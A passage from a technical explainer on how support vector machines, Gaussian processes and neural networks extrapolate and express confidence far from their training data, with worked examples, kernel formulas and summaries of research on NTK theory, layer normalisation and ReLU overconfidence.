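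These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a bounded region, because the extra term also shrinks the region. Another of his experiments comes closer. He used machines trained on pairs of classes, computed the constant probability that remote points receive, and set the rejection threshold one millionth below or above it. Only the higher threshold gives a bounded region. It did better in almost all cases, with more than 99% confidence on the overall measures. The effect of such a small change suggests that many test inputs were far enough from the support vectors for their probabilities to be very close to the constant. However, the higher threshold also rejected more inputs from known classes.

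The specialised machine's advantage depended on the features. Mendes Júnior also ran the methods on ImageNet photographs from 360 classes, using features from a neural network trained on 1,000 other classes. Several methods scored close to 100%, and the ordinary support vector machine was significantly better than the specialised one. On features from a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another image dataset, the specialised machine beat the ordinary one but lost to the PI-SVM.

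### Bounded regions can still be wrong

A bounded region can be very large. Dividing γ by 100 while keeping A and b fixed makes the theorem's radius, √(ln(A/|b|)/γ), ten times as large. Unknown inputs can also lie close to known ones. In the airplane, cat and truck network described earlier, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, so a bounded region around the cats would have included many dogs.

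Rejecting remote inputs is correct only if they belong to none of the known classes. This is a reasonable assumption for digits that were missing from training, but not for the agency's homes. If the agency forces b below zero, the region its machine classifies as selling for more than €300,000 becomes bounded, and a home of 400 square metres falls outside it. A linear machine whose f rises with floor area would classify that home as selling for more than €300,000, and it would probably be right, because larger homes tend to cost more. Its region for expensive homes is unbounded, which would count as a serious fault in open-set recognition.

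## What does a Gaussian process predict far from its data?

A support vector machine with an RBF kernel gives the same answer for all inputs far from its training data, with no sign that they are unfamiliar. A Gaussian process returns a standard deviation with each prediction, which might help the agency judge how far to trust a price for 400 square metres. The formulas for the prediction and its standard deviation show when the standard deviation is a reliable guide.

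### The posterior formulas

Suppose that each training output yᵢ is the unknown function's value at xᵢ plus random noise with variance σ². Before it has any data, the Gaussian process has a prior mean m(x), which is the expected output at x, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. After conditioning on n examples, the function's value at any input x has a normal distribution, called the posterior, with

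mean(x) = m(x) + kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

variance(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

- r lists the n differences yᵢ − m(xᵢ) between the observed outputs and the prior mean.
- kₓ lists the n kernel values k(xᵢ, x) between the new input and the training inputs.
- K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between the training inputs themselves.
- σ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K, which reduces the influence of each noisy observation.
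- k(x, x) is the prior variance at x.

The product (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ is a list of n weights, so the posterior mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences in r. In the noise-free case, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that these weights minimise the expected squared error at x, and the posterior variance is that minimum error. The observed outputs appear only in r, which is not in the variance formula. For a fixed kernel, the standard deviation therefore depends on where the training inputs are and not on what the agency observed there.

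### Return to the prior

If the kernel decays with distance, every entry of kₓ approaches zero as x moves away from the data, while K, σ² and r stay the same. The mean then approaches m(x) and the variance approaches k(x, x). The variance approaches its limit faster because kₓ appears twice in its formula.

Suppose the agency uses an RBF kernel with a length scale of 20 square metres, the distance at which the correlation between two prices falls to about 0.61. It sets the prior mean to €270,000 and the prior standard deviation to €60,000, which roughly match its past sales. A home of 400 square metres is more than 12 length scales beyond the largest home in the sample, so the model predicts €270,000 with a standard deviation of €60,000. The 95% interval runs from about €152,000 to €388,000. This is the widest interval the model can produce, but it is still far too narrow if large homes also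 sell for €3,000 per square metre, because the home would then cost €1.2 million.

If the agency instead used a prior mean of €3,000 per square metre of floor area, the same formulas would predict €1.2 million at 400 square metres, again with a standard deviation of €60,000. The 1,000 sales have practically no effect on either prediction, beyond any part they played in the choice of prior.

Returning to the prior is still safer than some common alternatives. *Inference at the data's edge* (Cho, Kim and Hazlett, 2024) compares a Gaussian process with ordinary regression on x and x², and with kernel regularised least squares, which fits nearly the same curve as the Gaussian process. The ordinary regression's uncertainty band widens away from the average input, but its width at a point doesn't depend on whether there are data nearby. The band of kernel regularised least squares shrinks beyond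 the data, because it is calculated on the assumption that the true curve returns to the average output there, as the fitted curve always does.

In a simulation with training inputs between −3 and 1, only the Gaussian process's uncertainty band contained the true curve throughout the region beyond 1. That curve stayed within the range the prior allowed, but a real quantity, such as the price of a villa, might not.

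### One observation and two kernels

Take a single noise-free observation, y = 2 at x = 1, and a prior mean of zero. The formulas reduce to

mean(x) = 2k(1, x) / k(1, 1)

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(1, x)² / k(1, 1)

An RBF kernel with variance 1 and length scale 1 is exp(−distance²/2). At x = 4 the distance is 3 and the kernel value is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. The predicted mean is therefore about 0.02 and the predicted standard deviation is about 0.9999.

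The linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ describes straight lines through the origin whose slope has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the only data point is an exact observation of y = 2 at x = 1, the slope must be 2. The prediction at x = 4 therefore has mean 2 × 4 / 1 = 8 and variance 16 − 16 = 0.

| x | RBF kernel: mean (standard deviation) | Linear kernel: mean (standard deviation) |
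|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (0) | 2 (0) |
| 2 | 1.21 (0.80) | 4 (0) |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.99) | 6 (0) |
| 4 | 0.02 (1.00) | 8 (0) |

Both models fit the observation exactly. If the true function is 2x, the RBF model's 95% interval at x = 4, from about −1.9 to 2.0, misses the true value of 8. If the true function flattens out, the linear model is wrong, yet its predictive standard deviation is zero. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the linear model predicts 7.92 at x = 4 with a standard deviation of 0.40, but this uncertainty only allows for other straight lines, not for curves.

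The standard deviation is therefore correct only if the kernel is correct. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* states that the usual 95% interval will not contain the truth 95% of the time unless the true function is a sample from the prior with the chosen kernel. If the observation had been 200 instead of 2, the RBF model's standard deviation at x = 4 would still have been about 1. The usual remedy is to fit the kernel's settings to the observed outputs.

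### An error bound and its missing number

For noise-free data there is also a guarantee that involves no probability. Each kernel has a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points and the limits of such sums. Each function f in the space has a norm ‖f‖, which for the usual kernels is larger for less smooth functions. The squared norm of a sum Σ cᵢk(xᵢ, ·) is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

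If the target function f* belongs to this space and the prior mean is zero, then at every input x

|f*(x) − mean(x)| ≤ ‖f*‖ × standard deviation(x)

The posterior standard deviation at x equals the largest error that interpolation can make there on any target with a norm of at most 1. Scaling a target scales its norm and its error by the same factor, so the error on a target with norm B is at most B times the posterior standard deviation.

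Near the data, the standard deviation is small and the bound can be tight. Far from the data, the posterior mean is close to 0 and the standard deviation is close to √k(x, x), so the bound becomes |f*(x)| ≤ ‖f*‖ × √k(x, x). This inequality holds for every function in the space, even without any data.

The bound also requires ‖f*‖, the norm of the unknown function. The posterior mean has the smallest norm of all functions in the space that pass through the data, so the data give a lower limit on ‖f*‖, which is 2 in the RBF example. They give no upper limit, because we can add any multiple of k(4, ·) − 0.011·k(1, ·) to the posterior mean. This extra function is zero at x = 1 and almost 1 at x = 4, so the sum still passes through the observation but can take any value at x = 4.

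*Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives a tighter bound, which replaces ‖f*‖ with √(‖f*‖² − ‖mean‖²). If the target's norm is 3, the largest possible error at x = 4 falls from 3 to about 2.2, but we still need to know the target's norm to calculate this.

The target may not belong to the space. With this RBF kernel, k(x, x) is 1 everywhere, so no function in the space can exceed its norm. The function 2x grows without limit, so it lies outside the space and the bound doesn't apply to it.

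### Tuning the kernel on the training data

People usually choose a kernel's length scale, variance and other settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed outputs under the prior. It depends on the kernel only through K, the matrix of the kernel's values at all pairs of training inputs. Two kernels that agree on those pairs therefore have the same marginal likelihood, however much they differ elsewhere.

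The agency could use the linear kernel, scaled to suit prices, or a capped version that treats every home above 150 square metres as if it measured 150. The two kernels are identical on the 1,000 sales. If those sales follow a line of €3,000 per square metre, the linear kernel predicts €1.2 million for a 400-square-metre home and the capped kernel predicts €450,000. If sale prices vary around the line with a standard deviation of €15,000, the predictions have standard deviations of about €1,800 and €700. The two kernels are again observationally equivalent candidates, but each gives a narrow interval around its own prediction.

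Kernels that look alike to their users can lead to different conclusions. Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, start from a user's kernel and search an ever wider set of nearby kernels until one reverses a decision, such as whether to raise an alarm because a patient's heart rate may exceed 130 beats per minute. They then check whether a user could tell the two kernels apart, for instance by plotting random functions drawn from each prior. They found that switching between such interchangeable kernels changed decisions in heart-rate monitoring, forecasts of atmospheric carbon dioxide and the classification of handwritten digits. Their method can show that a decision is fragile but can't certify that it is robust, because the search might miss a kernel that reverses it.

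Learning a kernel's settings typically gives the best generalisation on in-distribution data, but Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023) showed in *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data* that it can generalise poorly on out-of-distribution data. They tried three remedies: learning how smooth the function should be, replacing the Gaussian process with a Student-t process (which gives extreme functions more probability), and deep kernel learning, which passes the inputs through a neural network before applying a kernel. They found some evidence for the first two and none for deep kernel learning.

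The third result may occur because a more flexible kernel can overfit in more ways when it is tuned by marginal likelihood. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) reports that deep kernels tuned this way can overfit even more than ordinary neural networks. The tuning tends to make all the training outputs strongly correlated, including those that should be unrelated. Training on small random batches reduced the problem.

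### Kernels built to extrapolate

A Gaussian process can carry a pattern beyond its data if the kernel's value doesn't simply fade with distance. The periodic kernel exp(−2 sin²(π·distance/p)) returns to 1 whenever the distance is a multiple of the period p. The accuracy of the predictions depends on the choice of p. With p = 3 and the single observation above, the process predicts exactly 2 at x = 4, 7 and 100, with a standard deviation of 0 each time. With p = 6, it predicts 0.27 at x = 4, with a standard deviation of 0.99.

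The spectral mixture kernel allows the data to determine the periods. For two inputs a distance τ apart, it is

k(τ) = Σ wₐ² exp(−2π²τ²σₐ²) cos(2πτμₐ)

Each term of the spectral mixture kernel is a wave with frequency μₐ and weight wₐ² that fades with distance at a rate set by σₐ. Wilson, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *GPatt*, explain why the RBF kernel can't single out a repeating pattern. A kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs is equivalent to a distribution of variance over frequencies. For the RBF kernel, this distribution is a bell curve centred on frequency zero, and tuning can change how quickly the functions vary but can't move the centre. The spectral mixture kernel can place bell curves at any frequencies. Wilson and colleagues used a version of it to fill in large missing regions of patterned images after training only on the visible part of each image.

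These predictions also eventually return to the prior. With one term of weight 1, a frequency of 1/3 and σₐ = 0.01, the prediction at x = 4 is 1.96 with a standard deviation of 0.19. At x = 100 the wave has faded, and the prediction is 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the prior from related datasets. The prior mean at x is the average of past curves at x, and k(x, x′) is the average product of their deviations from the prior mean at x and at x′. If the agency had price curves from 30 other towns, covering homes of up to 500 square metres, it could estimate how prices at 100 and 400 square metres vary together. Its prediction for a villa would still extrapolate from its own sales, but the other towns' curves would cover that size.

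Lin and colleagues tested this on carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory, using stretches of the record from 1975 to 2010 as the past curves. The forecast's typical error was 21.5% lower than that of a kernel an expert had designed for this dataset, with separate parts for trend, season and noise. This is one forecast of one series, and the method works only if the future resembles the earlier stretches.

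Their broader test ranked 16 forecasting methods on 97 time-series datasets. The table shows some of the average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process, RBF kernel | 12.4 |
| Gaussian process, spectral mixture kernel | 10.9 |
| Repeating the last season | 9.7 |
| Empirical Gaussian process | 7.6 |
| Best neural network (PatchTST) | 3.1 |

The spectral mixture kernel, which can represent periodic patterns, beat the RBF kernel but lost to simply repeating the last season.

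In the simplest continuous form of the empirical prior, the variance falls to the noise level beyond the range of the past curves, which would make the model most confident where it has no information. Lin and colleagues prevent this by making the prior return to an ordinary kernel outside that range.

### Average error when the inputs shift

The RKHS bound concerns the worst-case error. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived the average error of kernel regression under covariate shift in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Kernel regression gives the same predictions as a Gaussian process's posterior mean when the regression's smoothing penalty matches the noise variance.

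Their analysis splits the kernel into components φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Over the training distribution, the average product of two different components is zero and the average square of each is one. Each component has an eigenvalue ηᵢ, the weight that the kernel gives it, and the target is a sum of the components with coefficients aᵢ. With P training examples, regression learns on average a fraction Pηᵢ/(Pηᵢ + κ) of component i, where κ depends on the penalty, P and the eigenvalues. The unlearned remainder is rᵢ = aᵢκ/(Pηᵢ + κ). On the test distribution, these remainders cause an average squared error of

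Σᵢⱼ rᵢ rⱼ Oᵢⱼ

where Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs. Canatar and colleagues call the table of these averages the overlap matrix. A second part of the error comes from noise and the luck of the training sample, and its size depends on the diagonal of the same matrix.

Suppose the target and the kernel are both linear with one input, and the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. If the test inputs run from −2 to 2, the overlap matrix has a single entry, 4, so the average squared error is four times what it would be if the test inputs also ran from −1 to 1.

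A shift can also reduce the error if it favours inputs where the remainders are small or cancel out. Canatar and colleagues showed this on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines by searching for test distributions that lower or raise the predicted error. The results matched simulations of kernel regression and of wide neural networks. They only changed how often each image appeared, so the experiment did not test new kinds of input.

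Another experiment tested extrapolation. The target was a smooth wave, and the kernel was a sum of cosine waves with the same period. Training inputs were spread evenly over an interval. When the test inputs came from the same interval, about one training example per cosine wave was enough to recover the target. When they came from outside it, regression needed far more. Canatar and colleagues give both about 100 and 250 examples per wave. On a narrow interval, some components have eigenvalues close to zero, so their learned fraction Pηᵢ/(Pηᵢ + κ) stays near zero until P is very large.

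Using the theory requires the test distribution and the target's coefficients, which the agency doesn't have for villas. The derivation uses a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, although its predictions agreed closely with the simulations. The theory applies to neural networks only when they behave like kernel machines, as very wide ones can. In the wave experiment, the kernel also had the right period from the start. If part of the target lies outside the kernel's function space, regression never learns that part, however many examples it has.

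## What does a neural network compute far from its data?

A neural network's layers, activation function and training procedure together determine what it outputs far from its data, although none of them looks like a choice about remote inputs. For a Gaussian process, the choice of prior mean and kernel determines the predictions there.

### Every ReLU network ends in straight lines

The ReLU network f(x) = x + 2·max(0, x − 1) outputs 0, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so it fits x² exactly at those points. Its first term can be written with ReLU units as x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). After its last bend, at x = 1, the network follows the line 3x − 2. At x = 10 it outputs 28, whereas x² is 100.

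The output of every ReLU network eventually follows a line like this along any straight path away from the origin. Each of the flat-sided regions described earlier corresponds to one pattern of which units are on (have a positive weighted sum) and which are off. A finite network has finitely many such patterns, and each region is convex. A straight path can't leave a convex region and come back, so after finitely many crossings it enters a region that it never leaves.

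This argument doesn't determine which line the network follows. We can add c·max(0, x − 2) to the small network without changing its outputs at 0, 1 and 2. The output at x = 10 becomes 28 + 8c, which is 100 for c = 9 and −12 for c = −5. The slope beyond the data therefore depends on which of these equally well-fitting networks training produces.

How a network extrapolates depends on its activation function. *Exactness at Inference* fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of 64 hidden units. With ReLU, a network whose slope near x = 3 is about 6 continues roughly as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. With sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the network leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 9, the true value at the edge of the data.

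GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes flat on the other, but the trained network grew in both directions because 34 of its units grew to the right and 30 grew to the left. At 200 and −200 it output about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with different widths and random starts, 14 grew on both sides.

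### The neural tangent kernel

We can find out which line training produces by following how each training step changes the output at an input x outside the training set.

1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the training error, here half the sum of the squared errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight. One step of size η changes the weights by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ).
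2. For a small step, the output at x changes by ∇f(x) times the change in the weights, which is −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) Θ(xᵢ, x). Here Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) is the tangent kernel, which measures how far a correction at one input moves the output at another.
3. In an ordinary network Θ changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the weights. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that this stops in the limit of infinite width. With suitably scaled random starting weights, Θ converges to a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It then stays constant because each of the many weights needs to move only very slightly.
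4. With a fixed kernel, training is kernel regression. If it runs until the network fits the data exactly, the output averaged over random starts is f(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists the training outputs. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noise-free data, a prior mean of zero and the NTK as its kernel.

A single network also has a random part left over from its starting weights, which the average removes.

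The model wx + b is a simple case of step 2. Its derivatives with respect to w and b are x and 1, so Θ(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. Since Θ(2, 2) = 5 and Θ(2, 10) = 21, a training step on the point x = 2 that raises the output there by 5 units raises the output at x = 10 by 21. With an RBF kernel, the output at x = 10 would stay almost unchanged.

For a ReLU network with one input, a constant second input of 1 and one infinitely wide hidden layer, the NTK is, up to a constant factor,

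Θ(x, x′) = [2(π − φ)(xx′ + 1) + |x − x′|] / 2π

where φ is the angle between the points (x, 1) and (x′, 1) as seen from the origin. This kernel also grows with distance. If we put the three training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) into step 4, the infinitely wide network outputs about 19.8 at x = 10. The average slope is 2.00 between x = 2 and x = 3, and it settles at 1.97 further out.

### How quickly the line appears

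The counting argument shows that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, but the last bend could be very far from the data. Xu and colleagues proved how quickly infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer approach linearity. Along any direction v from the origin, the network's slope at the point tv approaches a constant that depends on v and the training data, and the difference between the slope and this constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

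This is because few units switch on or off far from the data. A unit with random weights w and constant c is on at the point tv when w·v + c/t is positive. As t grows, c/t approaches zero, so only units with w·v very close to zero can still switch. The share of such units is about proportional to 1/t.

Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer on simple curved functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they drew 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to the outputs along each one, from the edge of the training region to ten times its size beyond. R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on the line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, though they write "always" in the main text. For comparison, x² has an R² of about 0.96 between 1 and 11, so a score above 0.99 allows only slight curvature.

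A ReLU network can be accurate far from its training data only if the target is almost linear along each direction from the origin. ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has corners but is linear along every direction from the origin.

A test point can be close to the origin and still relatively far from the training points. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proves that an infinitely wide network extrapolates quadratically in this case. Moving the origin, for instance by subtracting each feature's average, can therefore change how a network extrapolates.

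### When the line is the right one

A network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target is linear. Suppose the target is 3x and the network has one input and no bias terms. Each hidden unit is then on for positive inputs only or for negative inputs only, and the NTK is proportional to xx′ when the two inputs have the same sign and zero otherwise. If we train this network on the single example y = 3 at x = 1, it outputs 3x for every positive x and 0 for every negative x. Adding the example y = −3 at x = −1 makes it output 3x everywhere.

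Xu and colleagues prove the same for d inputs. If the training set contains d mutually perpendicular points and their opposites, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer recovers a linear target exactly, at every input. When they computed the kernel regression directly on 100 such training sets, the test error was zero to machine precision. A second theorem covers training points drawn from a distribution. If the distribution's support contains a connected set that reaches in every direction from the origin, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows.

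In experiments by Xu and colleagues with ordinary finite networks, extrapolation error was small when the training data covered all directions. It was much larger when they fixed one input at 0.1 throughout training, or allowed some inputs to take only positive or only negative values. A linear regression would need much less coverage, since it can identify a linear target from any d linearly independent examples, where d is the number of inputs. The network needs more because it can also represent nonlinear functions. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one way accidental correlations hurt. For example, if an image collection shows camels only in deserts, it lacks some combinations of features and therefore some directions.

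Their proofs of exact extrapolation for linear targets leave out bias terms. With the constant input from the earlier example, which acts as a bias, the infinitely wide network trained on y = x at −1 and 1 outputs about 6.4 at x = 10 instead of 10.

Xu and colleagues also tried other activations, and networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, extrapolated sums of tanh functions when the training range was wide enough, but not the other targets. With the activation x², two-layer networks extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking squares produces polynomials of higher degree. Networks with cosine activations extrapolated cosine targets with one or two inputs but were hard to train with more. So choosing the activation well requires knowing roughly what the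 target looks like, as choosing Fourier features did for the sine wave. Xu and colleagues use the good results on linear targets to explain why some graph neural networks extrapolate.

### One normalised layer

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that for any infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU or similar activations, some finite training set makes the average output over random starts unbounded. Their construction uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, so that their effects on a remote input can't cancel. The three points above are one such set. Not every training set has this effect. If all the training outputs are zero, for example, the function is zero everywhere. They add that inputs with many features are very unlikely to meet their condition on directions by chance, because most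 pairs of such inputs are almost perpendicular.

Ziomek and colleagues prove that if a network has layer normalisation anywhere, even in a single layer, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C, however large x is. In the example above, which has no layer normalisation, Θ(x, x) is x² + 1. For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. If an input becomes ten times larger, the numbers in the layer also become about ten times larger, and the division cancels the increase.

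A bound on the output follows in three steps.

- As with any kernel, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√Θ(x, x) for every function f in the RKHS. This follows from the reproducing property, by which f(x) is the inner product of f with Θ(x, ·), a function whose norm is √Θ(x, x). Since Θ(x, x) is at most C, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√C.
- The trained network f(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹y has the squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, this is at most (y₁² + … + yₙ²)/λ_min.
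- The sum of the n squared targets is at most n·max|y|².

Together these give

|f(x)| ≤ √(C·n/λ_min) · max|y|

for every input x and every finite training set with λ_min above zero. The paper prints a bound that grows only with the square root of max|y|. That can't be right in general, because doubling every target doubles the network's output. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that a finite bound exists.

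In the three-point example, normalising the hidden layer just before the ReLU changes the kernel to [2(π − φ)cos φ + sin φ] / 2π, which depends only on the angle φ. The table compares the resulting predictions.

| x | x² | Small ReLU network | Infinitely wide ReLU network | The same with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 19.8 | 4.6 |
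| 100 | 10,000 | 298 | 197 | 4.6 |

Here C is 1 and λ_min is about 0.0625, so the bound is √48 × 4, or about 28, several times larger than the values the network approaches. The gap can be much larger when two training inputs lie close together, because λ_min is then almost zero. The agency has 1,000 sales within a range of 100 square metres, so the bound for them would be finite but probably too large to be useful as a forecast.

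### Bounded is not the same as right

Ziomek and colleagues trained finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, using five random starts for each. Outside the data, networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge in a straight line. Those with at least one normalised layer levelled off quickly, wherever the layer was. Only the networks without normalisation therefore extrapolated the straight line correctly. An agency predicting home prices from floor area would also do better without the normalised layer if prices keep rising in proportion to area.

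In a second experiment, Ziomek and colleagues used a dataset of 45,730 proteins with nine features each. The networks predicted how far a protein's atoms deviate from a reference structure. The researchers trained them on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. The scores are R², here the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for, averaged over ten random starts.

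| Model | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network, every hidden layer normalised | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network, only the first normalised | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Network, only the second normalised | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network, no normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins, which fits the theory. But bounded predictions can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary ensemble of decision trees also has bounded predictions, because its output is constant beyond its outermost splits, yet XGBoost had the lowest score on the larger proteins. The average error also rose with surface area for all the networks, most steeply for those without normalisation.

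In a third experiment, the networks estimated people's ages from more than 20,000 photographs of faces with five ethnicity labels: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. Ziomek and colleagues trained on the first four groups and tested on the fifth, with 250 random starts. Networks with a normalised first hidden layer had an R² of 0.47 on the unseen group and 0.68 on the familiar ones. Normalising every hidden layer gave 0.42 and 0.66. Normalising only the second layer did worse on the unseen group, but clearly better than no normalisation.

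Ziomek and colleagues don't claim to have solved extrapolation, and they acknowledge that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

Normalisation can also reduce accuracy within the range of the training data if the layer is too narrow. With a single input and a normalised layer of two units, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always gives 1 and −1 in some order, so a network that computes its output from those two numbers can output only two values. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) generalises this to N inputs. If the normalised layer of such a network has N + 1 units or fewer, the network's error in reproducing its own input is at least ½ somewhere in the unit ball.

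### Why the training procedure matters

A finite, fully connected network with a normalised layer has a bounded output because the normalised numbers always have the same total size, so the layers after them can only receive inputs from a limited set. The size of the bound depends on the weights in those later layers, and many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well.

Ziomek and colleagues' Proposition 3.4 drops the assumption that gradient descent produced the weights and requires only that the weights minimise the training error. It shows that, for some networks with layer normalisation, no finite bound on the output holds for all inputs and all such weights. Adding a large multiple of a function that is zero at every training input leaves the fit perfect but can change the output elsewhere by any amount. The RKHS norm of the target had no upper limit for the same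 reason.

The bound in the previous theorem holds because infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent don't add such functions. Averaged over random initialisations, the trained network is the function with the smallest RKHS norm that fits the data. The guarantee therefore depends on both the architecture and the training procedure. Someone who had a trained network with layer normalisation, but didn't know how it was trained, could not use the formula and would have to calculate a bound from the weights.

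### Networks that learn their own features

The infinite-width theory leaves out feature learning, one of the main things that practical networks do. A finite network's hidden units change during training, so the features it computes become suited to the task. In the infinite limit, the kernel and the features are fixed before training starts, so the theory cannot describe feature learning, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) reports that infinitely wide networks can perform quite poorly compared with finite ones for this reason.

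We can still write a finite network's output in terms of tangent kernels by summing the small changes from step 2 over training, using the kernel at each moment. But the result is no longer kernel regression. In an ordinary kernel method, each training example has one weight that applies at every input. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) points out that here the weights depend on the new input as well as on the training data. The derivation of the bound fails at its first step, because there is no single RKHS with a fixed norm to work in.

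According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), there is a complete account of training, generalisation and Bayesian uncertainty for networks with a fixed kernel, but no comparable set of tools for networks that learn features. With a fixed kernel, penalising the distance of the weights from their starting values is the same as penalising the squared RKHS norm of the change in the network's function. This equivalence fails when the network learns features.

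The evidence that the fixed-kernel results carry over is therefore mostly experimental. The networks in Xu and colleagues' tests had at most 512 units per layer and those in Ziomek and colleagues' had 128, yet both behaved broadly as the theory predicts. These networks were small and their tasks fairly simple, and their outputs matched the theory more in general shape (a line or a plateau) than in exact value.

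Some theorems cover finite networks that learn features. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches of examples) with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under its assumptions, the hidden units end up aligned with a small number of directions, and units aligned with different directions are active on different subsets of the training inputs. Two training inputs have only four subsets, so even a network with 1,000 hidden units ends up with at most four directions.

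A network with fewer kinds of unit has fewer possible bends, and its output far from the data depends on the units that are still active there. For two training inputs that are exact opposites, with targets of equal size, the same paper derives exactly where the bends lie. This problem is much smaller than fitting 1,000 house prices, but the result doesn't require the kernel to stay fixed.

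## Are neural networks overconfident or cautious on unfamiliar inputs?

A classification network usually computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of a class is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all classes, and the largest probability is the network's confidence. Far enough out in any direction, each score of a ReLU network changes linearly with distance, so we can work out what happens to the network's confidence far from the data.

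### Scaling an input up

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence as close to 1 as we like.

As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one linear region, where the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ for some fixed vₖ and aₖ. One class has the largest vₖ·x, except in rare directions where two classes tie. That class's lead over each of the others grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability of that class tends to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

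Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's score grows by 0.5 more than the second's for each unit of scale. At scale 1 the first score leads by 0.5, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. At scale 10 it leads by 5, and the confidence is 0.993.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. If that constant is 10, the confidence reaches 0.993 at scale 100 instead of scale 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because remote inputs have the highest confidence. In a network built from RBF kernels, the probabilities on remote inputs instead become nearly equal for all classes, because the kernels fade as they do in a support vector machine.

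Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by ever larger factors. The median factor at which confidence reached 99.9% was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for one trained on photographs (CIFAR-10). Most of the scaled images had pixels brighter than the image format allows. But when the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

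As a remedy, they also trained the network to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise images, or versions of those images that an algorithm had slightly altered to raise the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10 without reducing accuracy on ordinary test images. But average confidence on photographs from a related dataset, CIFAR-100, stayed at 0.76, and scaling up the noise still raised confidence to 99.9%, at a median factor of 45.

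### Drifting towards a constant

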